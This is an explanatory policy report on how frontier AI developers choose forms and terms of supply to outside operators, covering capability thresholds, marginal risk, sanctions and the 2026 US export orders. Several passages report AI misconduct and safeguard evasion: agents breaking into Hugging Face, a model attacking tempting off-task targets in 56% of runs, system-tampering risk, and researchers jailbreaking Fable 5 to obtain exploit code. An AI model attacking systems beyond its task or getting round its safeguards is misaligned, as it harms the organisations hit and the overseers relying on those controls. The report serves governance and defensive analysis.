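# Criteria for Supplying Frontier AI Capabilities to Outside Operators

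## What it means to supply a frontier AI capability to another organisation

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable models of its time. Few companies can train one, but many organisations want to use one, so the companies that train these models supply them to others. They can do this in very different ways. A company can let an outside firm type questions into a web page, or it can hand over the weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up the model, after which the firm needs nothing more from the company. Several other forms lie between those two, and the company has to choose a form of supply or decline for each organisation that asks.

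### Who stands where in the chain

A small hospital might want to know whether an intruder could reach its patient records. OpenAI offers models that can find and exploit weaknesses in software, under the name Daybreak, but the hospital may have nobody who could run them. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), an action plan from April, acknowledged that many smaller hospitals, school districts and water utilities are in this position, and proposed to reach them through security vendors and similar go-betweens. By August this route was available, and OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) named sixteen firms, among them NCC Group, Sophos and Accenture, that may use the models in work for their clients. A day later, OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026) announced that customers OpenAI has approved can also reach the models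 through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models.

Suppose the hospital hires a security firm that uses an OpenAI model through Amazon Bedrock. OpenAI is the developer, because it trained the model and decides whether to supply it. Amazon is an intermediary between OpenAI and the security firm. The security firm is the operator, because it runs the model or builds it into its own service. The hospital is the end user, because it uses what the operator provides but never uses the model directly. *Your security vendor gets the frontier cyber model, you get the findings* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that access stays with the approved partner and does not pass to the client.

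These are roles, and an organisation can change roles from one deal to the next. A large hospital with its own security team could enrol and run the model itself, which would make it an operator. Amazon (2026) states that customers who use the Daybreak models on its platform need not share data with OpenAI, so whether a model is supplied directly or through an intermediary affects what the developer can know.

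Laws and industry guidance use other words for the same chain, and one of them is a trap. On the European Commission's *Article 3* page, which holds the definitions of the EU's AI Act, "operator" covers nearly everyone who supplies or uses an AI system, the developer included. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023), from a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, divides the work more finely. The nearest equivalents are these:

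| Role | In the example | EU AI Act | Partnership on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI | Provider | Model provider |
| Intermediary | Amazon | Distributor, if it makes a finished AI system available | Model hosting service |
| Operator | Security firm | Deployer; "downstream provider" if it sells its own system with the model inside | Model adapter or application developer |
| End user | Hospital | Deployer, if it uses an AI system itself; otherwise no role | No separate term |

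### Five forms of supply

The least a developer can supply is a finished result, which the recipient can use without being able to query the model. In 2020 the AI company DeepMind used its AlphaFold 2 model to predict the structures of proteins associated with COVID-19. It gave biologists the predictions but built no interface for them to run the model themselves. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, cites this as a way of sharing a capability without sharing the model. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for giving cyber defenders better AI tools than attackers have, extends the idea to services. In one of its schemes, the owner of a very capable system, perhaps a government, lets almost nobody else use it but offers to stage attacks on other organisations' networks to show them their weaknesses.

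The next form of supply is hosted access. The model stays on machines that the developer or its cloud partner controls, and the operator can send it requests over a network and build the answers into its own products. Some operators get only a chat window, while others get an API, a connection through which their software sends requests automatically. One supply chain can include two forms of supply, as in the hospital example, where the security firm has hosted access and the hospital gets finished results.

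An operator with permission to fine-tune can change how the model behaves by training it further, still without holding the weights. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes one method, in which the operator writes a grader, a program that scores each candidate answer, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI is withdrawing fine-tuning. It has closed the platform to new users, and according to a customer's post, *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, existing customers can start new training jobs only until 6 January 2027.

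When a model is installed on the operator's own site, the operator can run it next to its own data, sometimes with no outside connection. Sambi (2026), in *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*, describes two versions of this for Google's Gemini models. In the connected version, Google manages the software on the customer's hardware. The air-gapped version runs on hardware that Google supplies and has no outside connection. Tarre (2026), in *Google expands on-premises AI for sovereign data needs*, reported that Google says it cannot shut the air-gapped version down remotely. OpenAI has done something similar for the US government. In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network, was running OpenAI's o3 model. OpenAI says researchers from three nuclear security laboratories share the machine.

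The last thing a developer can supply is the weights themselves. Anyone who holds them in usable form can run, alter and copy the model and pass it on. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) points out that none of this requires the developer's cooperation or even its knowledge. Running the model does require money, however. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that Llama 3.1 405B, a large model whose weights Meta had published, needs at least eight Nvidia H100 processors even in compressed form, which cost about $200,000 at early-2025 prices, not counting servers. The paper uses this example to distinguish release (whether a component is available) from access (whether a given person can use it in practice). A university department may be unable to run a model that anyone may download, while a well-designed chat window lets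 people with no technical skill, including some who mean harm, use a closed model.

The five forms are ordered by how much the developer hands over, which is only a rough guide to how much harm could follow. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, warn that describing access as a "spectrum" can suggest that what people are able to do increases linearly along it, which is not necessarily true. For example, a finished result that contains a working method of attack could be more dangerous than months of chat with a model that refuses to write one.

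### Dual use

A capability is dual-use when the same skill serves both harmless and harmful ends. Suppose the security firm asks the model whether a flaw in the hospital's appointment system is serious. The most convincing answer is an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. The firm runs it and shows the hospital the result, and the hospital repairs the system. But the same code will also break into the appointment system of any other hospital running the same unrepaired software. Whether its use is defensive depends on who holds it, whose system they point it at and whether they have permission. The code doesn't show any of this, and the model may have no way to check.

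Shevlane adds that even a system its developer built only for beneficial purposes can become harmful if someone modifies it. A developer therefore has to consider what the operator could do with the model, both as supplied and after modification.

### Between release and secrecy

Until 2019, developers mostly released their language models openly. That year, OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, while it and outside partners studied possible harms. With GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the weights private and gave approved customers access through an API. It also set rules by use, treating keyword extraction as generally safe, forbidding spam, and deciding case by case on social media posts.

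Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, named this practice structured access and developed a theory of it. Researchers had been debating which information about a model to publish. Shevlane pointed out that a model is also a tool, and that a developer can let others use the tool while keeping the information, much as a keycard opens certain rooms of a building. Selective publication fails for dual-use technology because the recipient knows either too little to use it at all or enough to use it for anything. For example, the makers of DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot, worried about offensive output and published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could do nothing with it unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of the model. Published information also spreads, and nobody can take it back.

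Structured access replaces selective publication with two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what purposes. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the model or building their own version of it. Without these, the use controls would not last long.

One objection is that this arrangement concentrates power in the companies that own the models. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access, as they do for shops that sell alcohol. Shevlane also argues that open release spreads power less than its supporters suppose, because it lets each person use the technology but gives them no say over how anyone else uses it. The second argument seems sound within its limits, but the first depends on outside bodies agreeing to set the rules.

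A year later, Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, mapped the whole range of release options instead of arguing for one part of it. Using systems that developers had announced between 2018 and 2022, Solaiman distinguished six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access, access through a cloud or API, downloadable, and fully open. (Solaiman's "hosted access" means little more than a chat window; in this report, the term includes APIs.) The more open the release, the more thoroughly outsiders can examine the system and the less control the developer has over it. Solaiman also treated gating, the choice between admitting selected users and admitting everyone, as separate from the technical form of release. A developer can restrict even a downloadable model to approved people, though it cannot stop them from forwarding the file.

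Both works say more about how to release a model than about which organisations should get it, and in 2024 two papers found the same gap in the companies' own rules. In *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, Kembery and Reed (2024) examined safety frameworks, the documents in which developers promise tests and safeguards as their models grow more capable. The frameworks had no procedure for deciding which groups should get which kind of access, or when. OpenAI's mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for a trusted party. Anthropic's came closest, with a mention of tiered access. Kembery and Reed proposed that each company fill in a grid with user groups as rows and forms of access as columns. The grid gives little attention to commercial operators, placing partnerships in the same row as trusted auditors. Kembery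 and colleagues made a similar complaint about research, which had concentrated on access for the general public and neglected third parties.

The two papers share a lead author, so their findings are not fully independent. But Toh and Jain reached much the same judgement of safety frameworks and regulation in September 2026. The companies have since written more of their rules on this question into trusted access programmes, which give vetted users more capable or less restricted models than the public gets.

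### More power, more safeguards

OpenAI's April 2026 action plan calls for stronger vetting, security commitments, monitoring and use-case requirements as a capability becomes "more powerful or permissive". A more permissive model refuses less, and a developer can make an existing model riskier without making it more powerful, by relaxing its refusals for a chosen customer. OpenAI's Daybreak programme follows the plan's principle with two levels. Blue offers general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work. Red offers models that OpenAI trained specifically for cybersecurity, and is meant for more closely governed jobs such as penetration testing, in which a hired team breaks into a client's systems to show what a real intruder could reach.

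This principle is hard to dispute, but it gives a direction without specifying amounts. Help Net Security noted that Daybreak's safeguards vary by engagement, which leaves a good deal to the contract. The principle also works against weak organisations that need help. *Asymmetry by Design* observes that a more capable model usually calls for a more mature user, and on that rule alone the small hospital would be the last to get access. Supplying the capability through a security firm is one way round the problem. In its plan, OpenAI argues against confining such models to a very small number of partners, though it would gain customers if others accepted that argument.

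### The decisions open to a developer

"Deployment is not binary," the same plan states, and a developer with a request in front of it has at least five possible answers:

- Refuse the request.
- Wait, until a test has finished or a government has answered, for example.
- Supply a limited form, such as findings in place of hosted access, or a less capable model.
- Supply the requested form with conditions on its use, on security or on reporting.
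- Supply freely, on the ordinary terms that any customer gets.

The third and fourth often go together. Refusing and waiting also have downsides. Kembery and Reed say that too much caution delays safety research and leaves useful applications unbuilt. They advise the most care when a developer could not reverse its decision, as with downloadable weights, and suggest a trial period on a closely monitored API when the evidence is unclear.

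To choose among the five answers, the developer has to work through seven questions:

1. What would the capability add, for good and for harm, to what people can already do with other tools?
2. Do governments permit the supply?
3. Who is the operator, and does it qualify?
4. Which uses will the developer allow, and by whom?
5. Could anyone detect a breach of those conditions and stop it, and which form of supply would make that possible?
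6. What control will the developer keep once supply has begun?
7. What changes if someone can copy the product?

The order matters most at the fifth question. *Asymmetry by Design* sets out a similar procedure in six steps but places technical controls last, after the developer has settled how open or restrictive to be. A developer who follows that sequence strictly could promise a restriction before discovering that it cannot enforce it. If the developer asks the question before supply begins and a condition fails the test, it returns to the fourth question to choose a different condition, or moves to a form of supply that gives away less.

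## Assessing what the capability would add, for good and for harm

A developer can test what a model can do before anyone outside the company has used it. Establishing what the model would add is harder, because the developer must then compare the results with what people can already do without it. Suppose the hospital's security firm asks for a model that writes exploits. If both the firm and criminals could get equally good exploits from a tool already on the market, supplying the model would do little good and little harm.

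### Testing for dangerous abilities

The tests concentrate on attacks on computers, on biological and chemical weapons, and on harmful actions that a model takes without being asked. Cyber ability is the easiest to test, since an exploit either works or doesn't. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company assessed GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI began with ExploitBench, a set of known flaws that the model has to turn into working exploits. Astra scored 100%, but the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. During this test, it also found and used two zero-days, flaws that the software's maintainers don't yet know about. In a further assessment led by human experts,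 it built an attack that ran commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened an HTML file.

No such check is possible in biology, because nobody can responsibly build the weapon to see whether the instructions work. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that older models such as Claude Opus 4 had been far below the level at which they could help with dangerous research. According to the Greek news report *Η Anthropic απέτρεψε απόπειρα χρήσης της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (myportal.gr), it could no longer give that assurance for its current models. Mint's *AI for bioweapons* describes a case from the same disclosure, in which someone asked Claude to help write a grant application for work that would make the chikungunya virus more harmful. The research might have led to better vaccines, but the applicants planned to do it at a military institute, and Anthropic's systems blocked the request.

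Autonomous action needs another kind of test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then took the hardest tasks from that test and placed tempting targets around them, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went for the targets in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reported that Anthropic, after incidents of its own, raised its estimate of the risk that its models tamper with an organisation's systems from "very low" to "low". A developer can't remove this risk by vetting operators, because a model can misbehave even when its operator is honest.

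### What happens at a threshold

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the independent evaluator METR, defines capability thresholds as levels of ability that would pose severe risk and call for strong new safeguards. The steps a developer must take before supplying a model that has reached a threshold vary by company.

OpenAI uses two capability levels, High and Critical. A High model could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm" (quoted in *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, 2025), while a Critical model could open new ones. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and a Critical model also needs safeguards during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without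 human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

OpenAI acted on this before it was certain. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company had concluded by 1 September that Astra met the definition, and that it released the model to the public two days later. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cyber work, with Daybreak Blue customers to follow. Reaching even the highest threshold therefore changed the terms of supply but did not forbid it. The thresholds may change soon because OpenAI is rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

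Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) sets "critical capability levels" for Google DeepMind's models in weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research. When a model reaches one of the misuse levels, Google releases it only after an internal body uses a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards are good enough, to judge that the remaining risk is acceptable. The body also considers how widely the model will be supplied. Google may skip the full capability assessment when it gives a model to a few trusted testers and considers the risk low.

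Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for models that could sabotage important work, and one for the automation of research. None covers cyberattacks. Anthropic also promises less than it once did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. It now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not commit to following those recommendations on its own.

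### Added risk and the trouble with small additions

Added risk, which the literature calls marginal risk, is the harm that supplying a capability makes possible beyond what other available tools already allow. To estimate it, a developer has to choose a baseline, and that choice can determine the result.

Google defines its misuse thresholds by comparison with a world that has no generative AI, but when it decides on a release, it also considers the models that are public at the time. It reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if another model is as capable and has few safeguards. For one threshold, on new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic also suggests a fixed baseline, a world that has only the best models of 2023. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* made it a criterion that a risk be "net new".

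The argument for counting only what the capability would add is that when attackers can use another product, a refusal doesn't stop them but still leaves the defenders who asked without the capability. Anthropic also argues that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

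The objection is that small additions accumulate. If every company accepts any release that adds no more than 10 units of harm to what is already available, ten successive releases that each add 5 units would all pass. Together they would add 50 units, a total nobody agreed to. If companies measured harm against a fixed baseline instead, the third release would fail because it would bring the total to 15 units.

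Companies can also use each other's releases to justify their own. OpenAI announced in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as an argument that accounts for the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", but a rival's release is not unavoidable if it is partly a response to the company's own release.

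When a developer assesses a single request from one operator, it should measure the added, or marginal, risk, because that is the only part its decision can change. Over a series of releases, marginal risk alone is misleading, so the developer also needs to measure the total from a fixed baseline. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this problem. The company promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the marginal risk is small. When marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the risk report must be approved by both the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. These rules make it harder to quietly justify a release on the grounds that it adds little risk, but they don't limit the total risk across releases.

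### Claude Mythos Preview, April to June 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it publicly. The system card, the document that reports a model's tests, attributed the decision to the large increase in the model's capabilities. A commenter in *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier what do I think*, a LessWrong discussion, quoted the card's statement that the restriction did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets Anthropic's capability thresholds. A developer that consulted only its thresholds would have missed the danger that worried Anthropic most.

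That danger was the model's skill at attacking software. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, called it "strikingly capable" at computer security. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Autonomously Finds and Exploits Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's results, the model produced 181 working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, had produced two in several hundred attempts. Anthropic also found that Mythos Preview could discover and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, which is known for its security.

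Skilled people could already do such things, so the ability alone doesn't establish the added risk. The model changed who could do them and how fast. People with no security training could ask it to search for flaws overnight. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic worried most about the model's ability to build the parts of an attack and combine them into a complete one. Speed matters even when a flaw is already public. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) points out that much real harm comes from flaws that vendors have fixed but many users have not patched, and that the fix shows an attacker where to look. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reported that, in one test, a Mythos model took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a disclosed flaw in the core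 of Windows.

The same skills help defenders, so Anthropic supplied the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic's programme page, *Project Glasswing*, lists Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the first partners. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 2 June. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities between April and July.

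The figure of 10,000 counts flaws found, and a hospital is no safer until someone repairs the software it runs. In April, more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. In June, Anthropic described checking, reporting and patching as the bottleneck. The figure shows that the model works, but it overstates the benefit by the number of those flaws that remained open.

Anthropic also stated in its June announcement that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. Yet later that month it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which went only to trusted partners (a US government order then suspended access to both). Fable 5 automatically sends certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model that was already public.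 An attacker gets nothing new from requests that are rerouted correctly, so the added risk comes from those the system fails to catch.

Anthropic changed its position within a few weeks, apparently by giving up some precision in its safeguards to make them stronger. In early June it had described the difficulty as making safeguards both strong and precise. When Fable 5 launched, an Anthropic manager told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and that some legitimate work would also go to the weaker model. That is a reasonable trade, though outsiders had little evidence to check how strong the safeguards were.

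Later tests show how much of a model's capability such safeguards can withhold, at least on a benchmark. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten multi-stage attack challenges, five times each, under different levels of access. With ordinary access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With the first level of verified access, four attempts succeeded, and with the next level, 34 did. When an operator asks for a higher level, a developer needs comparisons like this to see what the change would add.

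### When others have the same capability

In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models between December 2026 and June 2027, and warned that some might release them without safeguards against misuse. OpenAI's Astra arrived before December, with safeguards. In November Anthropic began giving software makers 30 days instead of 90 before it publishes a serious flaw. It had seen different finders discover the same flaws more often as models improved, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). This suggests that defenders' head start is shrinking, although it doesn't show which models the other finders used.

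Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were some months behind the best closed models in general ability in late 2026. But a general lag is a poor guide to a particular skill. The number of Firefox exploits jumped in a single step from 2 with Opus 4.6 to 181 with Mythos Preview. Before citing an open-weight model as its baseline, a developer should run the same exploit tests on it.

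Assessors should also count open-weight and closed rivals differently. They should count everything an open-weight model can do, because anyone who holds the weights can strip out the safeguards. For a closed rival, they should count only what users can get despite its safeguards, which its developer can still tighten. One weakly protected rival can therefore lower the added risk of a new release more than several well-protected ones.

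### Weighing benefit against harm

A developer can compare the benefits and harms with a simple calculation. The units in this example are invented, and only their proportions matter. General supply would bring a benefit of 100 and an expected added harm of 300. Supply to 50 vetted defenders would bring a benefit of 60, because their software protects many other people, and an expected added harm of 6.

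| Supply | Benefit | Added harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, without safeguards | 100 | 300 | −200 |
| 50 vetted defenders, without safeguards | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| General, safeguards stop nine tenths of misuse | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| 50 vetted defenders, same safeguards | 60 | 0.6 | 59.4 |

Restricted supply is clearly better without safeguards, but adding them puts general supply ahead, 70 to 59.4, even though the model is no less capable than before. Anthropic's decisions in April and June follow this pattern.

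The result is sensitive to how well the safeguards work. If they stop a share *s* of misuse, general supply scores 100 − 300(1 − *s*) and restricted supply scores 60 − 6(1 − *s*). The two scores are equal when *s* is about 86.4%. At 85%, restricted supply is ahead again, by 59.1 to 55.

A more dangerous model needs better safeguards. If both harms were three times as large, the safeguards would have to stop about 95.5% of misuse before general supply became the better choice. In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new models because its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests, were not good enough for more capable models. According to Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), the delay is due to last six weeks and may run longer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the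 company held back GPT-6.1 Astra for similar reasons.

Safeguards also block legitimate work. In the example, if false alarms reduced the public's benefit by more than 10.6 units without reducing the vetted defenders' benefit, restricted supply would be the better choice. Releasing two versions, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, avoids part of this loss.

If a comparable model is available elsewhere, supplying this one adds less benefit as well as less harm. If both fall by half, general supply without safeguards scores −100 and restricted supply scores 27, so restricted supply still ranks higher. The decision changes only if the added harm falls much more than the added benefit. That could happen if criminals readily used a downloaded model while hospitals and banks needed a product with support and guarantees.

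Nobody can measure most of these inputs well. For example, a test's refusal rate can overstate the share of misuse that safeguards stop, because an attacker can try again. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. OpenAI has further layers of protection that could catch a persistent attacker, but no published test measures how much real misuse all the layers stop together.

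The expected harm depends on how many people would attack, how skilled they are and what they would have done without the capability. The benefit depends on attacks that never take place. Past incidents give some guidance on cybersecurity but very little on biological weapons, where a single event could outweigh every other harm and benefit. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

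A developer can still use the calculation by entering a range for each input and seeing whether the answer changes. If restricted supply is better throughout those ranges, the uncertainty doesn't affect the decision. If the answer changes within them, the developer has good reason to start with the vetted group, because widening access later is easier than undoing the harm from opening too early.

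## Finding out whether governments permit the supply

A supply that would do far more good than harm can still be illegal. Even if it is legal, government officials may ask the developer to hold it back. A developer should check for both problems before it negotiates, because the negotiation can itself break the law. Suppose the hospital's security firm sends an engineer to study a model's code before signing a contract. If the engineer is a foreign national and the code is subject to export controls, the developer may need a licence to show the engineer that code, even in its own office in California.

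### Export controls

In the United States, the Export Administration Regulations set out which goods, software and technology need a licence from the Commerce Department before they go to particular countries or buyers, or for particular uses. If a developer reveals controlled technology or source code to a foreign national, even inside the United States, the regulations treat this as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. The rule applies to the developer's own employees as well as the operator's, but permanent residents of the United States are exempt.

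It is less clear how far these rules cover AI models, and the answer may depend on the form of supply. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 controlled exports of the weights of advanced models. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the Trump administration chose not to enforce the rule, and Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it. On hosted access, the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Commerce issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Cloud companies have relied on those opinions since. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think the department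 lacks that power now.

Commerce has departed from this position once, in an order against two Anthropic models that lasted from 12 to 30 June 2026. Now that the order has ended, a developer's main concern is who the customer is and what it will do. For example, the regulations require a licence for some supplies that could reach military intelligence services in China or Russia. Commerce also keeps a blacklist of foreign organisations, but a customer's absence from it offers little reassurance, because S&P Global (2026) reported in July that the department had added no organisations since October 2025, its longest gap since 2008.

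A newer US rule, in force since 19 November 2026, requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rule may limit whom a developer can serve, even though it doesn't in itself forbid answering a Chinese company's requests, because a large Chinese customer could bring the cloud partner's chips under it. The developer should ask the cloud partner before promising such a customer anything.

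### Sanctions

Sanctions apply to services as well as goods, so they can cover hosted access even if it is not an export. The US Treasury publishes a list of blocked people and organisations, and American companies may not do business with them without permission. The ban also covers any company in which blocked people or organisations together own a stake of half or more, even if the company itself is not listed. A developer therefore has to check an operator's owners as well as its name. If the operator will resell the service, the developer also has to find out how the operator checks its own customers.

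These rules remain in force in December 2026, and the EU and the UK have their own lists. Governments often change the lists, and ownership changes too, so a developer has to repeat the check after supply begins. It can face a civil penalty even for a breach it didn't know about.

### Duties towards operators in the EU

The EU's AI Act does not require a developer to get a licence before it supplies a general-purpose model. However, Article 53 requires the developer to give documentation to any company that intends to integrate the model into its own AI system. The documentation must explain what the model can and cannot do, which uses the developer accepts and what the company needs technically to integrate it. It must also enable the company to meet its own duties under the Act, though the developer may protect its trade secrets.

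If the security firm builds the model into a scanning product that it sells in the EU, Article 53 entitles it to this documentation. If it only uses the model in its own work, Article 53 does not, and the firm has to request the information through its contract.

Developers have more duties when a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) poses this risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. An operator can also take on a developer's duties by changing a model enough. Commission guidelines from 2025 set the usual threshold at a third of the computing power used in the original training, and few operators will come close to that by fine-tuning.

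The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its signatories, who include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promise to answer an operator's request for further information it needs within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances. The Act's duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

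### The June 2026 orders

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. Under this framework, a developer could ask whether its model was a "covered frontier model", which would depend on a classified test of the model's cyber abilities. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and could work with the government to choose those partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

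Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. But this clause only limits how agencies may read section 3. Section 5 leaves intact any power they hold under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after the order.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report, and on the afternoon of 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, says that Lutnick ordered the company not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere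 without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would turn off both models for everyone. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it could not comply with the directive and keep serving Americans.

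Mayer Brown describes the two legal powers Lutnick relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the Commerce Department to place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The export regulations also allow the department to inform a company privately that it needs a licence because an item might reach a hostile country's military intelligence service. Commerce has often sent these "is informed" letters to companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment. Just Security explains that those letters require licences for dealings with specific customers, so a letter that covered every foreign national was unprecedented.

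Commerce had also never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or code, as controlled technology. The law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick's letter did not identify that item. Commerce contradicted its three earlier opinions by treating access through an API as an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers.

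The order ended in two stages. On 26 June, Lutnick issued a letter allowing Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations, including their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, in which Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June, Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

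*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also raised more false alarms during ordinary programming. The company also agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

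The letter of 26 June was far easier to obey than the first, because a developer can usually tell which organisation's account a request comes from but can seldom tell the nationality of the person typing. To keep serving some customers under an order like this one, a developer needs to already have on file where each operator is based, who owns it, and whether it can keep foreign nationals off the model if it has to.

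### Approved customers and an unpublished framework

The government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 Sol but did not order it to. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that, at the government's request, the company introduced the model on 26 June only to a small group of trusted partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* reports that there were roughly 20 such customers, all approved by the administration. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

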